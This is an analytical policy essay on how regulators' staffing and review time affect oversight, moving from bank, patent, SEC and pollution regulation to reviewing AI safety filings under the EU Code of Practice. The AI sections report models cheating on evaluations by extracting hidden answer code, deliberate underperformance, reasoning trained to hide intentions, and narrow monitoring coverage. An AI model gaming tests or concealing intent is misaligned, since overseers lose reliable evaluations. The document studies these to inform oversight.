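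Suppose a manufacturer borrows from two banks, and both estimate the probability that it will default within a year. This probability is a fact about the manufacturer, so the terms of the loans should not affect it. One bank has already moved its loan to the IRB approach, so a lower estimate reduces its required capital. The other is still waiting for approval and gains nothing from a lower estimate. Across many such pairs, estimates for the same firm in the same year were 22% to 29% lower for IRB loans, which reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

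The result held when the researchers controlled for differences between banks in each year, so the estimates were low not only because some banks were more optimistic than others. In the paper's 2016 version, Behn and colleagues found that the estimates banks used for regulatory purposes understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for their IRB loans, or 76% more. The banks also charged higher interest rates on their IRB loans than on loans still awaiting approval, which suggests that they knew the IRB loans were risky.

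The understatement was largest where banks gained most from it. It was greater for banks that were short of capital. It was also greater for apparently safe borrowers, because the official formula cuts required capital most steeply when estimates are already low. The understatement was much larger under the advanced version of the IRB, which relies more on the bank's own estimates. Mariathasan and Merrouche had found no difference between the two versions, but only small parts of the portfolios in their sample had approval for the advanced one.

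Banks do not seem to have lowered their risk estimates for existing loans, whose estimated default probabilities did not change significantly when they moved to the IRB. But in 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have had less reason to record unfavourable information that does not appear in a borrower's accounts, such as a loan officer's doubts about its management. If so, a reviewer could check every figure in a loan file without finding an error, because the unfavourable information was not recorded.

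German supervisors examined each model before the bank could use it, and often made banks wait for more data, but the risk estimates in the approved portfolios were still too low in every year to 2012, through both a recession and a recovery. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, all of which needed monitoring after approval. The study doesn't compare supervisors with more and fewer staff, so it cannot show how much of the bias a larger staff would have removed.

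An AI developer could do something similar by skipping the safety tests it expects to go badly, and every result in its filing could still be true.

Behn and colleagues mention other possible interpretations of their findings but do not weigh the IRB's drawbacks against its benefits. Banks that adopted it increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that did not, which may have helped some borrowers. The growth came partly at the expense of smaller banks, which could not afford the new systems.

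### Evidence in favour of risk weights

Detailed measures sometimes predict failure better than simple ones. When Haldane and Madouros repeated their test on about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, the risk-weighted ratio was a significant predictor of failure and the leverage ratio was not. They offer two explanations. American banks already had to meet a leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets that only the risk-weighted ratio would reflect. Or detailed measures may work better for small banks, whose risks are easier to estimate.

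An earlier paper, *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights. Evidence from 2007-10* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2012), examined 589 banks in 16 countries, including 178 that failed or needed rescue. It found that, for banks in countries that adopted Basel II early, the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor of failure when the risk of a crisis was low, and the leverage ratio was better when the risk was high. Risk-weighted ratios from the end of 2005 helped to predict which banks would fail, but by the end of 2006 only leverage ratios did.

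The researchers infer that risk weights contain useful information until banks come under stress and start to manipulate them. This is plausible, but the banks in their later study received their first IRB approvals in 2007, so approved credit models can hardly explain the change in ratios at the end of 2006. Banks may have found other ways to lower their risk weights, or the change may have been unrelated to manipulation.

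If this is right, a supervisor would lose the detailed measure when it most needed it, and might not realise this in time. That favours keeping both ratios, as Haldane and Madouros also recommend. They would put the leverage ratio on a more equal footing with the risk-weighted one because banks facing only a leverage ratio could respond by taking more risk with each euro of assets.

### How banks game the leverage ratio

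Banks can also manipulate the leverage ratio, because it depends on how assets are valued and which ones are counted. Mariathasan and Merrouche cite research by Harry Huizinga and Luc Laeven, who found that banks overvalued mortgage-backed securities and other property-related assets during the crisis. Overvaluing assets inflates a bank's reported capital, so even an unweighted ratio can overstate its health.

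The investment bank Lehman Brothers used repurchase agreements, or repos, to remove assets temporarily from its balance sheet. In a repo, a bank sells securities and promises to buy them back shortly afterwards. This is in effect a loan, so the securities normally stay on the bank's balance sheet. In transactions known as Repo 105, Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash it received and recorded the transactions as sales rather than loans. It used the cash to pay off other debts and bought the securities back soon after the quarter ended. This removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet at the end of its second quarter in 2008, a few months before it collapsed.

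Banks can do this with ordinary accounting if the ratio counts only on reporting dates. A bank with €3 million of capital and €105 million of exposure has a leverage ratio of just under 2.9%, below the Basel III minimum of 3%. If it lets €5 million of short-term loans expire on the last day of the quarter and uses the money to repay its own short-term debt, it reports exactly 3%. The next morning, it can borrow and lend the €5 million again.

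Supervisors can counter this kind of window-dressing without many experts. American regulators began asking banks for reports on surprise dates in 1869, and a modern supervisor could require a daily average. Repo 105 was harder to counter because an outsider had to know that the transactions existed and understand why the accounting was misleading. A blunt rule is therefore easy to check only if the regulator can trust the number it receives.

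### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023. The following month the Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, published an unusually critical review of its own performance. The Federal Reserve's Board in Washington sets policy, and its twelve regional Reserve Banks do most of the day-to-day supervision. The Reserve Bank in San Francisco supervised Silicon Valley Bank.

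The bank's assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were above the limit for deposit insurance, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day.

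Supervision had not kept up with this growth. Between 2016 and 2022, the assets of the American banking sector rose by 37% while the Federal Reserve's supervisory headcount fell by 3%. Each supervisor therefore had about 41% more assets to cover, although some of that increase was inflation. Scheduled supervision hours for Silicon Valley Bank fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank roughly doubled in size.

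In February 2021 the bank passed the $100 billion threshold for more intensive supervision, and the San Francisco team then grew from about 8 people to 20. The larger team issued six findings in November 2021 about how the bank managed its liquidity (its ability to pay depositors who want their money), and three in May 2022 about its board, risk management and internal audit. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

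Little happened as a result. Supervisors still rated the bank's liquidity as satisfactory in August 2022. They spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement that would have committed the bank to fix its management problems, and the bank failed before they delivered it. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in the bank's handling of interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a formal finding on them until November 2022. They were planning to downgrade its rating for that risk when the bank failed.

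### Headcount, will or rules

A shortage of staff helps explain why supervisors started late. The *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, lists too few examiners and hours among the reasons why supervision did not adapt as the bank grew. It also lists inexperience with large, complex banks, which supports Haldane and Madouros's view that supervisors' experience matters as well as their number.

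But headcount does not explain why 16 months passed between the liquidity findings and the failure, because by then the team had more than doubled and knew about many of the problems. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before acting, though no formal policy required this. In 2021 staff dropped a planned agreement about the bank's information technology because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Supervisors in San Francisco had formal authority to change the bank's ratings, but they usually sought agreement from Board staff first, which took time.

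The Board's staff, who checked the supervisors' work, did not notice a serious problem either. They rated San Francisco's supervision of regional and large banks "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2019 to 2022.

The rules made matters worse. In 2018 the Board raised the threshold for intensive supervision from $50 billion of assets to $100 billion, which delayed it for Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Supervisors then hesitated to prepare the bank for the stricter standards because senior officials did not want them to apply those standards early. Even after the bank crossed the threshold, it had long transition periods, and its first stress test by the Federal Reserve was not due until 2024. The thresholds and exceptions were so complicated that the bank and its supervisors spent much effort working out which rules applied.

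One requirement that no longer applied, the full liquidity coverage ratio, was fairly simple to check. It requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Under the rules in force before 2019, Silicon Valley Bank would have been about 9% short in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. The Federal Reserve cautions that the bank might have behaved differently under those rules, for example by limiting its growth to avoid them.

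A simple measure would not have helped supervisors if it missed the relevant risk. Supervisors of regional banks commonly looked at the share of funding that came from "core" deposits, which exclude large fixed-term deposits and brokered deposits. Silicon Valley Bank looked stable by this measure because its large, uninsured deposits were mostly of neither kind, so they counted as core. The share of uninsured deposits would have been just as easy to calculate and would have shown the danger.

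Supervisors may also fail to act on a clear breach. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests. The Federal Reserve says these failures violated its rules and should have led supervisors to demand immediate action. Instead, they accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as an operational matter.

*A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, a commentary from the think tank American Action Forum, disputes the blame the review places on the 2018 changes and puts more weight on inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate increases. The review itself concedes that the causes of a single failure are difficult to separate. Still, the staff increase in 2021 was followed by many more findings but not by quick enforcement. The same could happen to an AI regulator that hired more engineers if its leaders were reluctant to act on the engineers' findings.

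In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced a plan to cut the Board's supervision and regulation division by about 30%, to around 350 people, by the end of 2026. The plan covers staff in Washington, not the examiners at the Reserve Banks. Examiners might act faster with fewer people at the Board to consult, but if they still need the Board's agreement before they downgrade a bank, they could wait even longer for it.

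## Experiments on reviewers with more or less time

Silicon Valley Bank got a larger supervisory team because it had grown, so its history can't separate the effect of the extra staff from the effect of growth. Most comparisons have this problem, because regulators send more people to firms that are large or in trouble. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, found that American banks which received more supervisory hours had more bad loans and more volatile earnings, but this doesn't show that supervision harmed them. To measure what review time achieves, researchers need cases in which it changed for reasons unrelated to the firms.

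### Bank supervisors

In September 1983 the Federal Home Loan Bank responsible for Texas and four neighbouring states moved its head office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. The bank supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mostly took deposits and made home loans. Texas had sought the move since the 1950s, and it went ahead once Arkansas's congressional delegation was too weak to block it. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned rather than relocate. That left two field supervisors to oversee almost 500 thrifts. Later in the decade, each supervisor normally oversaw three.

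*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compared the district's roughly 170 federally chartered thrifts with those in the rest of the country between the end of 1981 and mid-1985. All followed the same federal rules. At the end of 1982, commercial property, construction loans and similar risky investments averaged 9.8% of assets. After the move, the district's thrifts increased that share by 3.3 to 5 percentage points more than other thrifts did, and they grew 15% to 21% faster.

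The gap had passed 7 points by the end of 1985. Early in 1986 the other districts lent 250 staff for a six-week burst of examinations, and the gap stopped widening. This makes the staffing explanation more convincing, since a rival explanation would have to account for both why the gap began to widen and why it stopped.

Kandrac and Schlusche roughly estimate that the loss of supervisors caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurer $5.4 billion. Failures in the district also cost more, by about 30% of the failed thrift's assets. One reason was delay, as the odds that a failed thrift had been short of capital a year earlier were about three times as high in this district as elsewhere.

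Meanwhile the district's thrifts reported slightly better capital ratios than thrifts elsewhere. They did this by counting items such as goodwill and deferred losses as capital, which accounting rules of the time allowed. Without those items, their capital fell by about 1% of assets relative to other thrifts. A clerk comparing each reported ratio with the legal minimum would have seen an improvement. The loss of expert supervisors therefore made a blunt measure less reliable too.

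The thrift system had something like clerks in its separate examiners, who worked for the federal board in Washington. They checked the books for technical compliance but had no authority to judge what a loan was worth or demand a correction. The supervisors who resigned could do both. Fewer examiners than supervisors left, and the examiners' checks did not prevent the increase in risk. But examinations per thrift also fell by 28%, and many were cut to less than a day, so we can't tell from this episode how well full mechanical checking would have worked without the supervisors.

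The main threat to the result is that several of the district's states depended on oil, and its price was falling. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore compared thrifts in Arkansas with thrifts in neighbouring Missouri, which was in another district. Both states produced little oil, and the gap was similar, at about 5 points. Commercial banks in the affected district had other supervisors and did not significantly increase their risky property lending. This is good evidence, but it comes from a single event, so it cannot rule out the effect of anything else that happened only to the district's thrifts in late 1983.

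The Dallas office lost nearly all its supervisors, so its case is weak evidence about a regulator that is moderately short of staff. Hirtle and colleagues studied a smaller difference. The boundaries of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts date from 1913 and no longer match where the large banks are. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, and the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A medium-sized bank can therefore be among the five largest in one district while a similar bank ranks tenth in another.

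Supervisors in each district concentrate on its largest banks. Time records from 2006 to 2014 show that supervisors spent more than twice as many hours on these banks as the banks' size, complexity and condition would predict. Hirtle and colleagues matched each of these banks with two similar but lower-ranked banks from other districts. Their sample had 2,959 quarterly observations of top-ranked banks between 1991 and 2014.

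The top-ranked banks had a share of bad loans about 25% lower, and their earnings were about 40% less volatile. They were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly. Most of the benefit appeared in downturns, so a government that cut supervision in a good year might see no harm for some time. In a separate estimate, a 20% increase in supervisory hours reduced the volatility of earnings by 9% to 10%.

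The extra hours did not produce significantly more formal findings, so an agency that judged its supervisors by the number of findings would have missed the benefit.

These results are less secure than those from Dallas, because nobody assigned banks their rank at random. The leading bank in a region may have more loyal customers or weaker competitors, and either could make it safer. Hirtle and colleagues matched banks on their share of local deposits and, in one check, on their stock-market value relative to their book value, but they acknowledge they can't rule out this explanation. When they allowed for differences between districts, the top-ranked banks still had steadier earnings, but the difference in the average level of bad loans was no longer statistically significant.

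### Patent applications and company reports

A patent examiner's work is more like reading an AI safety filing than a bank supervisor's is, because a supervisor can visit the bank, question its managers and return the next month. The examiner receives a technical document from someone who wants approval, searches earlier patents and publications for anything similar, and decides whether the invention is new and not obvious. In the United States this takes 19 hours on average. Examiners must presume that an application is valid, so they have to grant the patent unless they can state a reason for rejecting it.

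The US Patent Office gives examiners less time per application each time they move up a pay grade, on the assumption that senior staff work faster. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used these reductions to study how review time affects decisions, with data on about 9,000 examiners and 1.16 million applications decided by July 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical unit, so promoted examiners do not receive better inventions just because of their rank.

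| Examiner's pay grade | Hours allowed for an application in artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate since GS-7, all fields | Same rise, allowing separately for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 points | 3.3 points |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 points | 4.9 points |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
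| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.8 points | 8.4 points |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 points | 10.3 points |

The same examiners' grant rates rose by 10 to 19 percentage points as their time roughly halved. Rejections for obviousness fell the most. These take the longest to prepare because the examiner often has to combine several earlier documents to show that the invention was an obvious step. Examiners also contributed a smaller share of the earlier work cited in the patents they granted, which suggests that they searched less.

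Frakes and Wasserman tested whether senior examiners grant more patents because they are better at recognising good inventions. They looked at American patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Both foreign offices approved 44% of these inventions, but the rate was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted by GS-14 examiners than for those granted by GS-7 examiners. The additional patents granted by senior examiners were therefore probably weaker than average, although some may still have been valid.

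These figures give a rough estimate of how quickly review deteriorates when examiners have less time. The office granted 68% of applications overall, and Frakes and Wasserman estimate that it would have granted about 54% if every examiner had the hours of a GS-7. Examiners with the most time would then reject about 46% of applications, and those with half as much about 27%. Halving the time would therefore reduce rejections by around two-fifths, or by about a quarter using the smaller estimate in the table.

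For the invented AI office with twenty filings, deterrence would hold under one of these estimates and fail under the other. If halving the time spent on each filing made reviewers miss a quarter of the misreports they would otherwise catch, developers would still do slightly better by reporting honestly. If reviewers missed two-fifths, the expected penalty would be about €18 million, less than the €20 million gain from misreporting. So the patent evidence doesn't settle whether a small office should read every filing quickly or half of them carefully. It does suggest that the loss from reading quickly is at least somewhat below 50%, the level at which the two approaches would be equal.

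The main threat to the patent result is that promotion can also change how closely superiors check an examiner's work. The last two promotions in the table let examiners sign some or all decisions alone, which may have made them less careful. But grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in oversight. Grant rates then tended to fall the longer examiners stayed in a grade. After eight years at GS-14, an examiner's grant rate was more than 5 percentage points below its level just after promotion. Superiors are unlikely to have relaxed their checks at each promotion and then gradually tightened them. More plausibly, examiners slowly learned to find grounds for rejection in the time they had.

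Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) face a different kind of time pressure. They read companies' annual reports and send comment letters asking for explanations or corrections. According to an audit by the agency's inspector general (SEC OIG, 2025), they must review the reports of more than 7,400 companies at least once every three years. They also review filings for stock-market listings and takeovers, which often arrive in waves that the SEC can't predict.

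Ege, Glenn and Robinson (2020), in *Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality*, compared letters about regular reports from periods with unusually many of these deal documents with letters from quieter periods. The letters from busy periods were worse, judged by what the staff put into them, what they contained and how companies responded. In the quarter after the SEC closed a review from a busy period, share prices reacted less to the company's earnings, and the gap between what insiders and outside investors knew was wider.

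Deals tend to come in waves when markets are rising, and investors may then respond differently to any company's earnings. This is a reason to put more weight on the letters than on the later share prices. The study also can't show that a serious misstatement got through because the letters were weaker.

A second study of the SEC was more reassuring. More than 70% of companies end their financial year in December, so their annual reports arrive together every spring. *How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities* (2020) found that the SEC's staff sent fewer letters and took longer during this season, but concentrated on the most serious cases. It found no evidence that the staff missed serious problems more often.

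The difference may be that the SEC can prepare for a busy season that comes every year, while a wave of deals disrupts its plans. An AI office would probably face both. It could prepare for a fixed annual deadline, but several developers might release major models in the same month without warning. A standard format might help in either case. Xu (2024), in *Do Machine-Readable Disclosures Facilitate Regulatory Scrutiny?*, found that the SEC became more likely to comment on reports after companies had to file them in a format that computers read more easily, and that the increase was largest when the staff were busiest.

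### Choosing which factories to inspect

More inspections do not always improve compliance, even when they find more violations. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes a field experiment that researchers ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, covering 960 industrial plants. The plants had to keep their emissions below numerical limits, and the regulator often failed to carry out the prescribed minimum number of inspections. The experiment raised inspections to that minimum at a random set of plants, roughly doubling the rate.

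Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that these plants complied only slightly more than the others. The programme had worked well by the usual administrative measures. In a 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues report that the plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and more than twice as likely to be cited for a violation. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit.

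The regulator already had a good idea of where to look. When it could choose, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Most of the extra inspections went to plants it had reasonably decided to leave alone. The regulator found many ordinary violations on these visits, but it imposed severe penalties mainly on extreme polluters, so a plant slightly above the limit could be cited and still have little reason to clean up. In terms of the deterrence condition, the experiment raised the chance of detection mostly for plants that expected only a small penalty.

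Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This estimate is less certain than the experimental result because it is simulated from a model of how the regulator chooses plants and how plants respond. If the model is wrong about how much the regulator knew, the estimate could overstate the value of the regulator's choices. But the experiment supports the claim that a large increase in random inspections achieved little.

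This weakens the case for making enforcement mechanical when the regulator is weak. The experiment in effect required equal inspection of every firm, which is easy to administer and leaves officials less room for favouritism, but most of the additional effort had little effect on pollution. However, the limits that inspectors were checking were already numerical. Their discretion was valuable in deciding which plants to visit, and the experiment didn't test whether they should also have discretion over what counts as a violation. A government could keep a blunt limit and still let inspectors choose where to check it.

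That choice takes knowledge, which a new AI office would have to build up. Even in Gujarat, the regulator had poor information about pollution, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would have reduced emissions. An office with ten safety filings a year might be able to read them all, so it would need this knowledge more to choose which claims in each filing to test than to choose between developers. Under a compute threshold, the office would need this knowledge to decide which unreported training runs to look for.

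### Hurried reviews of AI safety filings

Patent examiners who run out of time grant the patent because the law tells them to. A rushed review of an AI provider's risk reduction would probably also favor the provider. The European Commission has to build a case before it can fine a provider for inadequate measures, so if its reviewers don't finish, the provider's own assessment stands. But when a provider disputes its model's classification as a systemic risk, the provider has to prove its case, so a hurried review would tend to leave the classification in place. A legislature that expects its regulator to be short of time can therefore influence which mistakes the regulator makes by deciding who has the burden of proof.

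The patent and SEC studies support the claim that detailed review gets worse when reviewers are rushed. They can't show how much better a blunt check would do, because none of these studies compared detailed and blunt rules by cutting the time of similar reviewers. A blunt check should suffer less because it takes less time, but the thrifts' inflated capital ratios show that it can still fail when nobody examines how a firm calculated its number.

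The size of the effects may also be very different for AI. Patent examiners, accountants and bank supervisors use long-established methods, while researchers are still working out which tests would reveal a dangerous capability. Extra time would help less if reviewers didn't know what to look for, but a shortage of time could do more damage because they would have no reliable routine to fall back on. Patent examiners got better at finding grounds for rejection over several years in the same grade, but AI reviewers might have to start learning again whenever developers changed how they build or test their models.

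## What it takes to review one AI safety filing

The invented AI office took 100 days to review a filing properly. A real office might need more or less time, depending on what providers file, which the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out in detail.

### What a provider files

A provider that follows the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code writes a framework for the whole company and a model report for each model.

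The framework describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks. For each main risk, it has to define measurable levels of capability, called tiers, including at least one the model has not reached. It also lists the safeguards the company would need at each tier, estimates when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far, and explains how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The company must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before releasing it. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of completion.

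The model report must contain:

- a description of the model, its versions, its expected uses and the standing instructions that steer its behaviour
- a detailed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, with safety margins and the conditions under which the argument would fail
- the results of all relevant tests, how the testers set them up and scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each
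- the safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour, and their limitations
- the security measures and the attackers they should stop
- any available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers
- an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months

Every provider has to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. A reviewer therefore has to read at least four risk assessments that draw on quite different sciences.

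The report is due by the day the model goes on the market. A provider that has already sent an interim report with its safety argument can send the full report up to 15 business days later if the AI Office thinks the provider is acting in good faith. The Code gives the office no time to read the report before release, so the provider earns money from the model during the review.

The provider must update the report when something seriously undermines the safety argument. If a deliberate change would do so, the provider must update the report before releasing the change. It must also send an update on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it is no riskier than a model the provider has already assessed. The provider reassesses its framework at least once a year.

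Each update comes with a list of changes and the reasons for them, so reviewers don't have to compare versions line by line. Changes between versions can be important. For example, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that the developer xAI dropped specific capability thresholds between the draft and final versions of its framework.

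Providers who don't sign the Code can expect to get more requests for information and to have to answer them in more detail, as Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Their filings would probably take longer to review, because reviewers would first have to work out how each company's methods correspond to the law.

### Checking the four main claims

A model report makes four main claims, and a reviewer needs different people and access to check each one.

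| Claim | People | Access | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities are below a stated level | A machine-learning engineer and a specialist in the risk, such as a biologist | Full test records, and the model with as few safeguards as possible | High for long tasks and repeated runs |
| Safeguards hold | People experienced in attacking models, and a specialist who can recognise a harmful answer | The model with and without safeguards, and monitoring records | Moderate, but high if testers retrain the model |
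| Model weights are secure | Security auditors and people who test defences by attacking them | Company premises, access logs and staff | Very little |
| Remaining risk is acceptable | Senior reviewers who understand the rest of the evidence | The unredacted report and the staff who decided to release the model | Almost none |

The Code suggests qualifications for the provider's own testers: a doctorate or equivalent experience relevant to the risk, having developed a recognised test, or three years of directly relevant work. A reviewer would need to be about as qualified to find flaws in these testers' work.

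**Capabilities.** To accept that a model is below a dangerous level, a reviewer has to agree that the company set that level correctly, that the tests measure the right ability, and that the model performed as well as it could. The last of these is the hardest to judge from documents, because it depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Testers can give a model better instructions, more computing time, more attempts or useful software, or train it further on similar tasks.

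Suppose a company's tier for cyberattacks covers any model that can solve at least half of a set of hacking tasks. Its model solves 20% with a simple prompt and one attempt, and 60% with good tools and ten attempts. Both scores are accurate, but a capable criminal would use the tools and the extra attempts, so the model has reached the tier. A reviewer who saw only the 20% score would wrongly conclude that the model is below it.

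The Code requires elicitation at least as good as that of the people likely to misuse the model, and methods that make it harder for the model to underperform deliberately. A reviewer can check which methods the report lists, but has to try a better setup to find out whether it would raise the score. If the score then passes the tier, the claim that the model is below it is false. If it doesn't, the reviewer still can't be sure that nobody else could do better.

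Even a reviewer who runs the tests may not get a clear answer. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release to estimate its time horizon, which is how long people need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours) when it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based partly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the general trend.

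A company could put any of the three figures in its report without inventing anything. The five random samples might alert a reviewer to the cheating, but if a model cheats in one run in ten, there is a 59% chance that none of the five contains any. With 30 samples, the chance falls to 4%. The AI Office can request a larger set, but it would take longer to review.

**Safeguards.** Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and use filters to catch harmful answers. The Code requires these safeguards to withstand deliberate attack, including attempts to retrain the model. A reviewer should find out who attacked the safeguards, for how long and with what access, and preferably have someone else try too. A tester who finds a reliable way around a safeguard can disprove the company's claim in an afternoon. If a month of attacks fails, the claim is more plausible but still unproven.

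Some safeguards also cover less than a reader might assume. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which examined the AI developer Anthropic's case for its model Claude Opus 4.6, recommended extending monitoring of Claude Code, a coding tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. A reviewer who only confirmed that monitoring existed would miss how little it covered.

**Security.** Each provider states which attackers its defences should stop, and these must include insiders and a group of outsiders comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. Fully imitating that attack would take ten testers three months, or 600 person-days in total, so a regulator would have to rely on smaller tests and on records.

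Much of the record-checking is routine. The Code lists specific measures, such as a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption, background checks on staff and a review of access rights at least every six months. An ordinary security auditor could check most of them without knowing much about AI. A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same purpose, but the auditor then has to judge whether they do. The security duties don't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

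**Acceptable risk.** The provider chooses the criteria for judging its own risk and can state its estimate in a single word, such as "moderate". A reviewer has to decide whether the criteria are reasonable and whether the evidence meets them. Stelling and colleagues graded the voluntary frameworks of twelve companies, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" without attaching a measurable condition. Frameworks under the Code may be more precise, but if they aren't, a reviewer will find it hard to show that a company has exceeded its own limit.

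A reviewer may also agree with a conclusion but not with the argument for it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low, but found significant weaknesses in the reasoning. METR's confidence rested partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A regulator reading a report on release day would not have that evidence, and would have to decide whether a weak argument for a plausible conclusion was a breach.

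### Recorded effort

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports resemble a regulator's work because METR read unpublished material and questioned the company. The reviews also show what a reviewer can learn by asking questions.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One concerned the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which monitors read for signs of bad intentions. A model rewarded in training for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide those intentions. Anthropic first replied that the amount of such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised its report. METR could not directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone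 into newer models, and it was able to interview only one employee.

In the Opus 4.6 review, METR criticised a survey of 16 staff that was Anthropic's main evidence that the model could not work as autonomously as an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace such a researcher within three months. Five had originally answered differently, and Anthropic had followed up with them. While preparing its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR wanted a more rigorous test of the model's abilities instead of a survey.

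Only one of METR's projects has a stated headcount. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a single METR evaluator worked at Anthropic's offices for three weeks. The paper warns that evaluators on a fixed schedule are more likely to run out of time before they reach confident conclusions.

Stelling and colleagues did a simpler kind of review, assessing whether a company had made a commitment but not whether the commitment was any good. They say that judging quality would require internal documents and data. They checked each of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which required 780 judgements and produced over 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions.

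| Review | Calendar time | People | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Small team, size not stated | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, one interview |
| METR, report on Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | Small team, size not stated | Unredacted report, answers on more than two dozen points |
| METR, one section of a company-wide report | 6 March to 27 April 2026 | Small team, size not stated | Unpublished supplement, discussions with staff |
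| METR, tests of GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | Not stated | Final model, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire |
| METR, on-site assessment at Anthropic | Three weeks | One | On site |
| Stelling and colleagues, twelve frameworks | Not stated | Two scorers and two reviewers | Public frameworks only |

None of these reviews has a published count of hours. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes similar durations for private audits: a few weeks to a few months for the lowest level of assurance, and several months for a level that includes staff interviews and unredacted safety arguments.

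METR's reviews may understate the time a regulator would need, because the companies cooperated voluntarily and Anthropic's staff answered questions in a shared chat channel. Anthropic could also veto publication of the two 2026 reviews, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. A regulator can demand answers and doesn't need permission to reach a conclusion, but a company facing a fine would probably send every reply through its lawyers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

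### The cost of a government testing centre

In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated what the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would need. CAISI evaluates models but does not regulate companies. IFP listed the AI-readiness tasks the government had given CAISI, estimated the staff needed for each, and checked its figures against evaluation organisations and similar bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

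It assumed a salary of $195,200 for every employee, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. It then multiplied this by 1.8 to cover the institution's other running costs, for a total of about $350,000 per person.

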